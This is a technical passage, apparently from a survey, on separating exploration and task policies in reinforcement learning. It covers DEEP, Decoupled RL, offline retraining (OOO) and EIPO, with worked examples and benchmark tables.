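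Another change deals with actions the agent has never taken. An ordinary value function learns only from past transitions, so it can't assign a high value to an untried action except by chance. DEEP mixes the learned exploration value Q with the highest value possible:

Q⁺ = wQ + (1 − w)/(1 − γ), with w = √(N̂/(N̂ + c))

The bonus is at most 1, so 1/(1 − γ) is what the agent would earn if every future step were completely new. With γ = 0.99, that is 100. If the learned value is 10 and the constant c is 1, an untried action gets a value of 100, an action with a count of 1 gets about 36, and one with a count of 100 gets 10.4.

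### How the two policies choose an action together

During training, the agent draws its actions from the product of the two policies:

β(a|s) ∝ π_task(a|s) · π_explore(a|s)

The exploration policy π_explore(a|s) is proportional to exp(Q⁺(s, a)/τ), where the temperature τ controls how strongly the agent prefers novel actions. Suppose the task policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, and the exploration policy gives them 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60. Multiplying the two probabilities for each action and rescaling the products to sum to 1 gives about 0.43, 0.53 and 0.04. The second action is now the most likely because both policies give it a moderate probability. The third is the most novel, but it remains unlikely because the task policy gives it a probability of only 0.01.

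With continuous actions, the agent can't list every action and multiply its probabilities under the two policies, so it draws 64 actions from the task policy, weights each by its probability under the exploration policy, and picks one at random according to those weights. The weights leave out the task policy's probabilities because drawing from that policy already accounts for them.

This approximation makes the agent explore less than the formula suggests. Whitney and colleagues set τ to 0.1, so an action whose exploration value is higher by 1 gets about 22,000 times the weight. Suppose the task policy gives such an action a probability of 0.001, and all the others are equally familiar. Under the exact product, the agent would choose the novel action 96% of the time. But the action has only a 6% chance of being among the 64 draws, so the agent takes it about 6% of the time. In effect, the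 agent picks the most novel of the actions sampled from the task policy. It can explore only if the task policy keeps some variety in its actions, as it does in SAC.

DEEP has no bonus weight λ. Its exploration temperature has a similar role, but it affects only which experience the agent collects, not what the task policy is trained to maximize. In an earlier version of the paper, *Rethinking Exploration for Sample-Efficient Policy Learning*, Whitney and colleagues report that results changed little when they varied this temperature from 0.01 to 1.

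### The grid and the two hallways

In the 40-by-40 grid where agents started with 20 episodes of skilled data, DEEP's task policy learned the best route as quickly as the agent without a bonus. During training, the agent without a bonus went straight to the goal in every episode and visited little else of the grid. The mixed agent found new cells slowly. DEEP explored far more of the grid, even though its task policy had already learned the way to the goal.

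The grid is much harder without the skilled data. If the start and goal are in opposite corners, an agent acting at random for 100 steps has less than a two-in-a-billion chance of reaching the goal. After 100 episodes, DEEP had visited most cells, while the mixed agent and the agent without a bonus had visited only a small fraction of them.

Another test used a long, narrow hallway in which the agent steers a small ball. A decoy goal near the start gives a reward of at most 0.1, and the real goal at the far end gives 1. Plain SAC settled at the decoy. With DEEP, the agent found the decoy first and then went on to the real goal. This shows the value of directed exploration, but it is little evidence for using a separate exploration policy, because the test didn't include a mixed agent. A large enough bonus might have drawn a mixed agent past the decoy too.

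Whitney and colleagues also built a hallway to defeat DEEP, with one very small goal close to the start. SAC's random movements kept the ball near the start, where it soon hit the goal. DEEP eventually found the goal too, but it took longer because it was drawn to unexplored parts of the hallway.

### Four robot tasks with and without easy starts

The main experiments used four tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated robot problems. The suite's designers had adjusted the tasks until at least one existing agent could solve each of them, so agents can learn them without a bonus. Whitney and colleagues therefore added harder versions:

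| Task | Original version | Exploration version |
|---|---|---|
| Ball-in-cup: catch a ball in a cup | The ball starts anywhere within reach, sometimes already in the cup | The ball starts below the cup |
| Reacher: move an arm to a target | The arm and target start in random positions, often close together | The arm points right and the target is on the left |
| Finger: turn a spinner to a target | The finger, spinner and target start in random positions | The finger points away from the spinner, which points down, and the target is at the top |
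| Walker: walk forward | The walker often starts upright, and its reward rises with its speed | The walker starts on the floor and earns reward for speed only at or above a target speed |

Only Walker got a sparser reward, because the rewards in the other three tasks were already sparse. The new versions of those three are harder mainly because the agent no longer starts near success by luck. Reacher and Finger became easier in one respect, since the policy has to handle fewer starting positions.

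Each agent had eight runs per task. On the original tasks, the mixed agent did much worse than plain SAC on two and about as well on the other two. DEEP matched SAC or did slightly better on all four. On the exploration versions, the mixed agent did better than SAC on two tasks and worse on the other two, while DEEP learned faster than either agent. After only 100 episodes, DEEP did about as well as both or better on all eight tasks.

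Designers can therefore use DEEP without knowing whether a task needs exploration, whereas the mixed agent would be about as likely to hurt performance as to improve it. This comparison depends on the bonus weight. Whitney and colleagues tried 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 and used 1, which did best overall. A smaller weight might have done less harm on the original tasks, but would also have given the agent less reason to explore on the harder ones.

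The mixed agent may also be an unusually weak baseline. *KEA* (2025) notes that novelty bonuses have improved exploration with on-policy methods such as PPO, but are harder to combine with off-policy algorithms such as SAC. The experiments also provide little evidence about robots that learn from camera images, because the state in each task consists of only 6 to 24 numbers. The kernel count would be a poor measure of novelty for images, so DEEP would need a different bonus.

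### Separation or faster updates

DEEP differs from the mixed agent in its separate policies, up-to-date bonus, fast updates and optimism about untried actions. Any of these could explain the results.

Whitney and colleagues gave the mixed agent separate value functions for the task reward and the bonus, but kept a single policy that maximized their sum. This agent did worse than the ordinary mixed agent on every task, so estimating the two rewards separately is not enough to produce DEEP's results. But they modified the mixed agent, not DEEP, so the test doesn't show how DEEP would perform with a single policy.

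Fast updates help on their own. In an empty 40-by-40 grid with no task reward, an agent with fast updates covered the cells sooner than an ordinary bonus-seeking agent. The bonus had no task to distort, so removing bias can't have caused the improvement.

The earlier version of the paper added the changes one at a time, first separate policies, then fast updates with recomputed bonuses, then optimism. Each step improved both exploration and task performance in a grid and in a continuous version of it, with four runs per agent. Without optimism, the agent took 4.2 times as long to visit every cell in the grid, but only 1.2 times as long in the continuous version.

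The first step in this series did not isolate the effect of separation. When the researchers separated the policies, they also raised the exploration policy's learning rate, and the agent then covered the space faster even without task reward. At least part of that gain must have come from faster learning. In the continuous version, the mixed agent's policy was still visibly biased after 1,000 episodes, which is clearer evidence for separation.

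DEEP's advantage in the robot experiments probably has different causes on the original and exploration versions of the tasks. SAC already learns the original tasks without a bonus, so faster exploration can't add much there. DEEP's advantage over the mixed agent on those tasks must come mostly from avoiding harm, either by keeping the bonus out of the task policy or by not training on outdated bonuses. On the exploration versions, fast updates and optimism probably account for much of the gain. The robot experiments should have included a single-policy agent with fast updates and recomputed bonuses, because without that comparison we can't tell how much each change contributed.

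Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth (2023), in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives*, object that separate policies add complexity and can make learning unstable, and that the exploration policy still has to learn from a changing bonus. Their method, SOFE, uses one policy and includes the visit counts in the state it observes. They compare the problem to a reward that differs between odd and even steps, which seems to keep changing unless the agent can tell which kind of step it is on. In the same way, the bonus 1/√N follows a fixed rule for an agent that can see N.

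SOFE improved the results of several kinds of bonus, but it also enlarged the set of states the agent has to learn about. Its policy still maximizes the sum of the two rewards, so it remains biased while the bonus lasts. Designers could use SOFE to train a separate exploration policy. Most methods that separate exploration still train a policy to maximize a bonus, according to *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026), which replaces that policy with a tree search in a simulator.

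### In what sense the task policy is unbiased

Whitney and colleagues call DEEP's task policy unbiased because it reflects the current estimate of the best action in each state. Its objective excludes the exploration bonus, regardless of how large the bonus is or how long it lasts. But the estimate comes from experience that the exploration policy helped collect.

In the earlier example, one arm pays a fixed 0.5 and the other pays a random amount that averages 0.55. If the explorer pulls the random arm 25 times, the observed average falls below 0.5 in about 31% of cases, and the task policy then prefers the wrong arm. With 400 pulls, this happens in about 2% of cases. The task policy's objective is the same in both cases, but its error rate depends on how often the explorer pulls the random arm. The hallway built to defeat DEEP is a more extreme case, because the task policy could learn nothing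 about the small goal until the agent had touched it.

DEEP reduces distribution shift by drawing its candidate actions from the task policy, so the data contains many actions the task policy might take itself. But if the task policy assigns almost all its probability to a bad action, the explorer has few alternatives to try.

SAC prevents this by rewarding the policy for acting randomly as well as for doing the task. The task policy in the robot experiments therefore had a mild exploration incentive. Plain SAC has the same incentive, so this doesn't affect the comparison between them. But although DEEP removed the novelty bonus from the task policy's objective, that objective still included a reward for randomness alongside the task reward.

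The mixed agent and DEEP also collected different experience, so their scores don't show how much of the mixed agent's trouble came from its objective and how much from its data. The Atari agents' scores have the same limitation.

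## Learning the task from another policy's data: Decoupled RL and offline retraining

In DEEP, the agent explored by choosing among actions that its task policy had proposed, so the task policy learned from behavior close to its own. In two other methods, the task policy doesn't propose actions. In Decoupled RL, the exploration policy chooses every action, and the task policy learns from the resulting data as it comes in. In offline retraining, designers train a new task policy from scratch after exploration ends, using everything the explorer recorded. Both methods worked with bonuses large enough to ruin an agent trained on the mixed objective. But a policy can learn poorly from another policy's data, and in some tests the separate task policy did worse than an ordinary agent.

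### An explorer that does all the acting

In Decoupled RL, Schäfer and colleagues train the exploration policy on the mixed objective, and the task policy acts only when they test it.

The explorer always learns with A2C, a simple on-policy algorithm. The task policy learns with A2C, PPO or deep Q-learning. Q-learning can use the explorer's data as it is, but A2C and PPO have to multiply each update by the correction described earlier, the importance weight:

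ρ = π_task(a|s) / π_explore(a|s)

Suppose in some state the task policy goes right with probability 0.95 and the explorer goes right with probability 0.05. A step to the right gets a weight of 19, and a step to the left gets about 0.05. In 100 steps from this state, the explorer goes right about 5 times and left about 95 times. The total weights are about 95 for right and 5 for left, which matches the task policy's probabilities, so the correction is accurate on average.

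But it depends almost entirely on five steps. The explorer has a 36% chance of never going right in a batch of 20 steps, and the update then contains almost no information about the action the task policy prefers. If the explorer goes right only once in 1,000 steps, that one step gets a weight of 950.

Clipping the weights is a common remedy, but it introduces an error. With a maximum weight of 1, the steps to the right would have a total weight of 5, the same as the steps to the left, so the task policy would learn as if it went right only half the time. The weights also correct only for the choice of action, not for which states the explorer visits. To correct for the states too, the algorithm would have to multiply the weights of all the steps leading to a state, and just five steps with a weight of 19 give a product of about 2.5 million.

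### A hallway where exploring conflicts with the task

The two test tasks were DeepSea, with N from 10 to 30, and Hallway. In DeepSea, an agent that seeks novelty tends to move toward the prize. Schäfer and colleagues designed Hallway so that exploring conflicts with earning reward.

The agent starts at the left end of a corridor, and the goal is 10, 20 or 30 cells to the right. The corridor ends at the goal in half of the versions and continues for the same distance beyond it in the other half. The agent can move left, stay or move right. Staying and moving right each give a reward of −0.01. The agent receives a reward of 1 when it first reaches the goal and another 1 for every ten steps it stays there. An episode lasts twice as long as the walk to the goal.

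In the shortest hallway, a perfect agent walks for ten steps and stays at the goal for ten, which earns 2 − 0.20 = 1.80. But with a count bonus and λ = 1, the first visit to each cell beyond the goal earns a bonus of 1, as much as ten steps of staying. Most of the ordinary agents and some of the decoupled ones learned to reach the goal and then step back and forth between it and the cell before it. This earns 1 − 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.85, so a score of 0.85 usually means that the agent found the goal but didn't learn to stay there.

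Each agent trained for 100,000 episodes in five runs with different random seeds. The scores below are averages over 100 tests spread across training, so they reflect both how fast an agent learned and how good its final policy was.

### Too much bonus and too little

Schäfer and colleagues tried nine bonus weights in the smallest DeepSea grid and in a short hallway with ten cells beyond the goal. The table shows the results with the count bonus. "Coupled" is an A2C agent that trains a single policy on the mixed objective. The other two agents each have a separate task policy, one trained with A2C and the other with Q-learning.

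| λ | DeepSea: coupled | DeepSea: separate, A2C | DeepSea: separate, Q-learning | Hallway: coupled | Hallway: separate, A2C | Hallway: separate, Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.17 | −0.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.67 | −0.17 |
| 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.84 | −0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.84 | −0.13 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.84 | −0.16 |
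| 2 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.84 | −0.15 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.67 | −0.13 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 0.82 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.88 | −0.09 | 0.80 | 0.17 |

Between λ = 0.25 and λ = 2, having a separate task policy made little difference for A2C. With λ at 10 or more, the coupled agent did badly, while the separate A2C policy kept most of its score. At λ = 100 in the hallway, the separate policy scored 0.80 and the coupled agent scored −0.09. An explorer with such a large bonus has little reason to stay near the goal, but the task policy can still learn where the goal is from the explorer's data.

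Separation doesn't help when the bonus is too small. With λ = 0.01 in the hallway, the separate A2C policy scored 0.17 and the coupled agent scored 0.67. Those scores would fit one successful run in five for the separate policy and four in five for the coupled agent. The difference could be luck, especially since the separate policy scored higher at λ = 0.1.

A separate task policy is protected from a bonus that is too strong, but it can't make up for too little exploration. A test of how fast the bonus fades also supports this. Normally each visit raises the count by 1. When each visit raised it by only 0.01, the bonus faded far more slowly, and the separate A2C policy scored 0.84 in the hallway, compared with −0.06 for the coupled agent. When each visit raised it by 100, the bonus faded very fast, and the separate policy scored only 0.17, compared with 0.67 for the coupled agent.

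### Gains and failures at a bonus weight of 1

Neither approach was consistently better at λ = 1, the value at which the researchers had tuned the coupled agents' other settings. The table again shows results with the count bonus. The two numbers after "Hallway" are the distance to the goal and the number of cells beyond it.

| Task | Coupled, A2C | Separate, A2C | Separate, PPO | Separate, Q-learning |
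|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSea 10 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| DeepSea 14 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| DeepSea 20 | 0.74 | 0.42 | −0.01 | 0.40 |
| DeepSea 24 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| DeepSea 30 | −0.01 | 0.09 | −0.01 | 0.10 |
| Hallway 10, 0 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.73 | −0.13 |
| Hallway 10, 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.80 | −0.15 |
| Hallway 20, 0 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.56 | −0.05 |
| Hallway 20, 20 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.55 | −0.12 |
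| Hallway 30, 0 | −0.33 | 0.55 | −0.20 | −0.17 |
| Hallway 30, 30 | −0.06 | 0.22 | −0.06 | −0.10 |

Separate task policies helped most in some of the harder tasks. Schäfer and colleagues report that in DeepSea 24 and two of the longer hallways, these policies needed up to 40% fewer episodes than the best coupled agents to reach high scores. This comparison uses the best bonus for each method, so the count-bonus scores above don't always show the same advantage.

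In DeepSea 14, however, the separate A2C policy scored 0.65, compared with 0.94 for the coupled agent. Its importance weights were unstable during training, and some sharp drops in its score coincided with swings in the weights. Clipping the weights gave similar results.

The separate Q-learning policy did well in DeepSea 14 but scored below zero in every hallway. Schäfer and colleagues suspect distribution shift. Unstable importance weights can't be the cause, because Q-learning doesn't use them. Q-learning could find the best solution, which few of the other agents ever did, but it didn't keep it. In the hallway test with λ = 10, its five runs averaged 1.60 at the best of the 100 evaluations, close to the perfect 1.80, but only 0.04 over the whole of training.

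A 2026 result seems at first to count against separation. The agents that Wahab and colleagues tested on DeepSea act on the sum of a task value and a bonus value. To learn these values, the algorithm has to assume that the agent will next take either the action with the highest sum or the one with the highest task value alone. Under the second assumption, RND failed on DeepSea, as mentioned earlier, and so did a related method called ACB. Under the first, both quickly learned the best policy.

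Wahab and colleagues traced the difference to a side effect of the training set-up. Under the first assumption, a constant shared by all the network's outputs kept rising. This raised the bonus values of actions the agent had never tried, so the agent tried them. Under the second assumption, the constant didn't rise, and the agent left much of the grid unexplored. The researchers' own method, which is designed to make untried actions attractive, did better when the algorithm assumed the action with the highest task value. The bonus in the learning targets thus helped RND and ACB by accident, because it made up for a weakness in how they explore.

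### Holding the two policies together

The explorer in Decoupled RL still receives the task reward, so λ still affects where it goes. Schäfer and colleagues also trained it on the bonus alone, in DeepSea 10 and in the hallway with 20 cells on either side of the goal. The explorer and the task policy then diverged further. The task policy still learned to solve DeepSea, although the explorer never scored well there. In the hallway, the task policy learned less well.

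To limit the divergence, the researchers added a penalty to the training loss. For the task policy, it is α · D, where

D = Σ π_task(a|s) · (log π_task(a|s) − log π_explore(a|s))

The sum runs over the actions, and α sets the strength of the penalty. D is the KL divergence, which is zero when the two policies are identical. In the earlier example, where the task policy goes right 95% of the time and the explorer 5%, D is about 2.65. If the explorer went right half the time, D would fall to about 0.49, and the importance weight for going right would fall from 19 to 1.9. The researchers applied such penalties to the explorer, to the task policy and to both.

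With suitable values of α, the penalties kept the policies close and made scores steadier, even when the explorer received only the bonus. Results over a wider range of settings were mixed. In the hallway with λ = 4, penalties on both policies raised the score from 0.67 to 0.83. In DeepSea with λ = 10, stronger penalties lowered it from 0.93 to 0.74, and the score was 0.44 when the explorer also received no task reward. With a slowly fading bonus in DeepSea, penalties lowered the score from 0.55 to 0.15.

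A plausible reason for these losses is that a penalty on the task policy pushes it to act like the explorer. If the explorer is chasing a large bonus, the task policy then picks up some of the bonus's influence, which separation was supposed to prevent. A penalty on the explorer could cause losses by discouraging it from trying actions that the task policy avoids.

### Starting the task policy again from scratch

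Mark, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Offline Pretraining for Online RL*, changed how the task policy learns instead of keeping it close to the explorer. Their method is called OOO, for offline-to-online-to-offline, and has three stages:

1. If there are recordings of earlier attempts at the task, the exploration policy trains on them first.
2. The exploration policy acts for a fixed number of steps and learns from task reward plus an exploration bonus, for which the researchers use RND.
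3. A new task policy trains from scratch on all the recordings and all the explorer's data, using only the task reward and a pessimistic algorithm.

A pessimistic algorithm gives low values to actions it has little data about. Suppose one slot machine has paid an average of 0.55 over 400 pulls, and another has been pulled once and paid 1. A learner that trusts the averages picks the second machine. An optimistic learner adds 1/√N to each average, where N is the number of pulls. It gets 0.60 and 2, so it also picks the second. This makes sense for exploration, because one more pull will help show whether the first was luck. A pessimistic learner subtracts 1/√N and gets 0.50 and 0, so it picks the first machine. This is safer for a policy that can't collect more data before its designers use it.

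*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, also describes optimism as suited to an agent that can test its guesses and pessimism as suited to one that has to learn from fixed data. Pessimism also needs less coverage from the data. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), guarantees for ordinary methods require data that covers every policy the learner might choose. A pessimistic learner can do about as well as any single policy that the data covers well. This matters for a task policy that has to learn from an explorer's data, because that data rarely covers all policies evenly.

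Errors can also build up when a learner estimates values over many steps, because each Q-learning target relies on the highest estimate in the next state. If every state contains an untried action whose value the network overestimates by 0.1, the errors add up as they pass back from state to state. With γ = 0.99, values end up too high by about 9.9, even if the most the agent can earn is 1. An agent that collects its own data soon tries the overrated actions and corrects the estimates, but a learner with fixed data can't correct them this way.

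Mark and colleagues mostly use implicit Q-learning (IQL), which avoids the problem by never estimating the value of an unrecorded action. It gives each state a value near the top of the range of its recorded actions' values. If the recorded actions in a state have values of 0 and 1 equally often, their average is 0.5. With the setting that Mark and colleagues use for mazes, IQL gives the state a value of 0.9 instead, because it weights errors from falling below the better actions' value nine times as heavily as errors from exceeding the worse actions' value. The policy then learns to imitate the recorded actions, with more weight on those with values above the state's.

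### A wall, an apple and a bonus of 5

A small example shows what retraining can recover. The agent is a point moving on a plane, with a wall between it and an apple that gives a reward of 1. It starts with 100 recorded paths, all of which go over the top of the wall. That route is 2.0 units long, while the route underneath is about 1.1.

An agent that trained on these recordings with IQL and then practiced without a bonus stayed near the recorded route. With a count bonus weighted at 5, it explored widely and sometimes reached the apple from below. But the bonus for an action stays above the apple's reward until the agent has taken that action about 25 times in the same place. So while much of the plane was still unexplored, the best policy for the mixed objective didn't go to the apple.

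None of the explorer's attempts followed the best route from start to finish. A new policy trained pessimistically on those attempts, with only the task reward, still found that route. It could combine good pieces of different attempts because value spreads backwards from the apple along any recorded steps that connect, even if they come from different attempts.

### Robot hands, kitchens and mazes

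The main tests used six simulated tasks that start with recordings. In three, a robot hand moves a ball, opens a door or turns a pen. In the other three, a robot arm completes a series of jobs in a kitchen. Mark and colleagues compared OOO with four methods:

- IQL without a bonus
- Cal-QL, another method that trains on recordings and then practices, also without a bonus
- PEX, which keeps the pretrained policy, trains a second one and combines the two
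- TD3 + RND, in which a single policy trained with TD3, a standard off-policy algorithm, pursues the mixed objective

OOO can explore with either IQL or Cal-QL. Scores are normalized averages over five runs. The two Cal-QL columns show results after 250,000 steps, and the others after 1 million steps for the hand and 4 million for the kitchen.

| Task | IQL | OOO with IQL | Cal-QL | OOO with Cal-QL | PEX | TD3 + RND |
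|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move ball | 23 | 61 | 11.7 | 25.6 | 0 | 1 |
| Open door | 84 | 94 | 87.2 | 90.8 | 0 | 2 |
| Turn pen | 97 | 97 | 74 | 96.4 | 6 | 59 |
| Kitchen, partial | 85 | 99 | 85 | 71.6 | 77 | 0 |
| Kitchen, mixed | 63 | 85 | 70.5 | 69 | 41 | 0 |
| Kitchen, complete | 48 | 70 | 65.3 | 96.5 | 91 | 0 |
| Average | 66.7 | 84.3 | 65.6 | 75 | 35.8 | 10.3 |

OOO raised the average by 26.4% with IQL and by 14.3% with Cal-QL, but it did worse than plain Cal-QL on two of the kitchen tasks. OOO adds both an exploration bonus and a second training stage to these methods, so the gains have more than one cause.

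Harder tests used recordings with the most useful parts removed. In two mazes, the recordings contained nothing near the goal. In a hammering task, they ended at about the point where the hand begins to grasp the hammer, so none showed the hammer hitting the nail.

| Task | IQL | OOO with IQL | Cal-QL | OOO with Cal-QL | PEX | TD3 + RND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, four-legged robot | 0 | 21 | 0 | 0 | 29 | 0 |
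| Maze, moving point | 127 | 217 | −2 | 33 | −2 | 233 |
| Hammer | 6 | 104 | 17 | 41 | 6 | 13 |

OOO with IQL had by far the best average score, 157% above plain IQL, mostly because of its result on the hammer task. PEX did better than OOO with IQL in the robot maze, and the single-policy TD3 + RND did slightly better than it in the point maze.

Mark and colleagues also tested two walking tasks with no recordings, in which agents seldom earned a reward. RLPD, an efficient off-policy method, never succeeded without a bonus. With the RND bonus, its success rates on the two tasks were 18% and 37% with a single policy, and 48% and 98% with a retrained task policy. This comparison comes closer to testing separation, because both agents had the bonus. But the single-policy results varied greatly between runs, and retraining in the harder tasks included another change.

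That change drew part of each training batch from steps that had earned the reward. If only one step in 10,000 earns a reward, only about one in 39 ordinary batches of 256 steps contains such a step. Using separate policies makes this easier, since designers can rebalance the task policy's data without affecting how the explorer behaves. But some of the improvement in the harder tasks probably came from the rebalancing and not from removing the bonus.

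### Testing whether the bonus was to blame

Retraining might help only because the new policy starts from scratch. Networks that have fitted early data too closely can lose some of their ability to learn, which researchers call primacy bias. To test this explanation, Mark and colleagues trained another new policy on the explorer's data but kept the RND bonus in its reward, fixed at the level the bonus had reached. This policy did substantially worse than the one trained on task reward alone.

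The two policies were trained from scratch on the same data and differed only in whether their reward included the bonus. Neither the Atari benchmark nor the DEEP experiments included such a comparison, so this is the most direct evidence so far that the bonus itself makes the learned policy worse.

The bonus also lasted longer than designers might expect. In the robot maze and the ball task, it was still well above zero at the end of training, and in the maze it grew. In the ball task, adding RND to IQL lowered the score, but a policy retrained on data from the agent with RND scored higher than IQL without RND.

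Pessimism was also essential. When the researchers used TD3, which isn't pessimistic, to retrain the task policy on the data that had worked for IQL, the value estimates exploded and the policy learned nothing useful. Decoupled RL's Q-learning policy wasn't pessimistic either, which may partly explain why it failed in the hallways. It did work in small DeepSea grids, where the explorer can cover most of the possible actions. Mark and colleagues cite an earlier study that found ordinary algorithms sufficient when the data covers enough of the environment.

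Offline retraining needs more computation than training a single policy. The IQL version used 2 million training updates for each task policy. In the robot maze, reusing the previous task policy's networks to save time gave significantly worse results than training new ones from scratch.

The results also depend on the settings of the final stage. For the version with Cal-QL, the researchers shrank the network or stopped training early when they saw signs of overfitting, and in the hammer task they divided the rewards by 100 to keep training stable. They could make these changes without collecting more data. But designers who can't test a policy before using it can't be sure which settings are best.

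### Letting the task policy make its own mistakes

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, measured how much worse an agent performs when it learns from another agent's data, with no bonus involved. They used DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment and trains its policy inside that model. In each of 31 tasks, one agent learned by acting, while a second agent that never acted trained on the same batches of data in the same order. Otherwise, the two agents differed only in the random starting weights of their networks.

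The second agent generally did worse. In a simple maze, the agent that had acted reached the goal along a path through places that appeared about 650 times in the data. The second agent got lost in places that appeared about 37 times. Its policy had learned to exploit errors in its model, and it had never been able to try its plans and find out that they were wrong. Even with an exact copy of the first agent's model throughout training, it did worse, though only slightly in some tasks.

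A task policy in Decoupled RL is in a similar position, because the explorer corrects its own mistakes but not the task policy's. This helps explain why separating the two policies can lower scores even when the bonus does no harm.

More varied data reduced the problem. Chen and colleagues trained some of the acting agents with two policies, one for exploring and one for the task. In several tasks, agents that learned only from a pure explorer's data matched an agent that had practiced the task. They did much worse in two difficult tasks (making a four-legged robot run, and picking up and placing an object) because much of the data was unrelated to the task.

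For the running robot, an equal mix of task reward and exploration reward produced better data than either reward alone. The best mix varied between tasks. So a weight like λ still matters with a separate task policy, but it affects the quality of the data rather than the goal the task policy learns.

Agents that learned from recorded data generally did as well as agents that had acted in the environment throughout training, provided they could collect 10% of their data themselves. Another version collected more data only when its model made unusually large errors, and it needed to collect 5.67% of its data on average. However, detecting these errors required regular test runs, which also take place in the real environment.

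DEEP's task policy gets some of this practice automatically. Mark and colleagues tried something similar in one environment by letting the explorer continue from each newly retrained task policy. The explorer's scores improved greatly, but the task policies' scores hardly changed.

### How pessimistic the task policy should be

Pessimism brings back a tuning problem much like the exploration bonus's. A common method subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the predicted reward, and designers have to choose the penalty's weight. A higher weight keeps the policy closer to familiar situations.

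*Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the best degree of pessimism depends on where the policy will be used. The researchers trained policies with different degrees on the same recorded data, then let them practice further. The most pessimistic policy did best when the task stayed the same, but the most optimistic one did best when the researchers changed the rewards and how the environment responded. The same reversal appeared in four settings with different tasks and data.

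Their method, HiP3, keeps a pool of policies instead of choosing one weight in advance. A bandit algorithm picks a policy at each step according to the current state, and that policy continues to learn. HiP3 had the best average score on both unchanged and changed tasks. But it learns which policy to use by acting in the new task, so it can't help designers who need a finished task policy before deployment.

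## Keeping the mixed reward under a constraint: the EIPO experiments

The main alternative to full separation keeps the bonus in the final policy's reward but limits how much task reward the policy can give up for it. Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), introduced in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022), lets the final policy pursue the bonus only if it earns as much task reward as the best policy trained on task reward alone. On 61 Atari games, EIPO beat training without a bonus more reliably than plain RND did. A version of Decoupled RL included in the same tests scored nothing in the game where RND helped most.

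### From a constraint to a changing weight

Let J_task(π) be the discounted task reward that a policy π earns on average, and J_bonus(π) the discounted bonus, with λ already included. EIPO looks for the policy that maximizes

J_task(π) + J_bonus(π), subject to J_task(π) = J_task(π*)

where π* is the best policy for the task. The constraint is an equality because no policy can earn more task reward than π*.

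Chen and colleagues turn the constraint into a penalty by using a Lagrange multiplier, a number α ≥ 0 that sets the price of falling short. The policy then maximizes

J_task(π) + J_bonus(π) + α · (J_task(π) − J_task(π*))

The part with π* is the same whatever π does, so it has no effect on which π is best. Without it, the policy maximizes (1 + α) · J_task(π) + J_bonus(π), which is the return from a reward of

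r = (1 + α) · r_task + r_bonus

This is still a mixed objective. Dividing it by 1 + α shows that it has the same best policy as the usual sum with a bonus weight of λ/(1 + α). That weight is two thirds of λ at the starting value of α = 0.5. It never exceeds λ, and it approaches zero only if α grows without limit.

The algorithm adjusts α during training:

α ← α − β · (J_task(π_mixed) − J_task(π_task))

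Here β is a step size, and π_task is a second policy, trained only on task reward, that stands in for the unknown π*. If the mixed policy earns less task reward than π_task, α rises and the bonus counts for less. The opposite happens if the mixed policy earns more.

Suppose one slot machine pays a task reward of 1 per pull and another pays a permanent bonus of 3. With α = 0.5, the mixed policy values the first machine at 1.5, so it pulls the second and earns no task reward. The task policy earns 1 per pull, so with β = 0.1 each update raises α by 0.1. After about 15 updates α passes 2, the first machine is worth more than 3, and the mixed policy switches to it. The two policies now earn the same task reward and α stops changing. The designers didn't have to know the size of the bonus, but if it were 100, the switch would take almost 1,000 updates.

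EIPO's update rule only compares the task reward of two policies. If neither has ever earned any, the difference is zero and α doesn't change, even if there is much left to find. The rule is therefore narrower than Chen and colleagues' description of EIPO as increasing the bonus when exploration is required and suppressing it when it isn't.

The constraint also doesn't distinguish between policies that earn the same task reward. Among those, EIPO's objective is highest for the one that collects the most bonus. An agent that jumped back and forth over a skull once it had no more points to collect, as the RND agent did, would satisfy the constraint.

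### Two policies that take turns

The constraint gets stricter as the task policy improves. Early in training, the task policy may earn almost no reward, so the mixed policy can explore freely.

Collecting separate data for the two policies would require more interaction with the environment, so the task policy and the mixed policy take turns playing and both learn from the same data. Each stage is mainly meant to improve the policy that isn't playing. EIPO switches policies when the current stage stops making progress, and it updates α at the end of each stage in which the task policy has played. Switching after every batch of data gave worse results, which Chen and colleagues attribute to too little training of each policy.

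Both policies learn with PPO, so they need importance weights to use each other's data. PPO clips these weights, here to between 0.9 and 1.1. If a step turns out well and the task policy is much more likely to take it than the mixed policy was, the weight exceeds 1.1 and the task policy learns nothing from that step. EIPO therefore depends on the two policies staying similar, and its derivation assumes that they are identical whenever the task policy starts to play.

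The two policies share the layers that process the screen. This saves memory, but training one policy can damage the other, as may have happened in Never Give Up. To prevent this, whichever policy is playing also trains on its own objective.

EIPO thus already contains a policy whose reward excludes the bonus. It uses that policy as a baseline for comparison and a source of data, but aims to produce the mixed policy.

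### A corridor with moving distractors

Chen and colleagues first tested EIPO on a small map with a goal at the top and a corridor along the bottom. The agent sees only a small area around itself and receives a reward of 1 for each step it spends at the goal. The corridor contains dots that appear in new places every episode, so RND keeps giving the agent a bonus for them.

Over five runs, the dots distracted the RND agent, which earned less than an agent without a bonus. EIPO did best. The agent without a bonus earned slightly less than EIPO, possibly because it never reached the goal in some runs.

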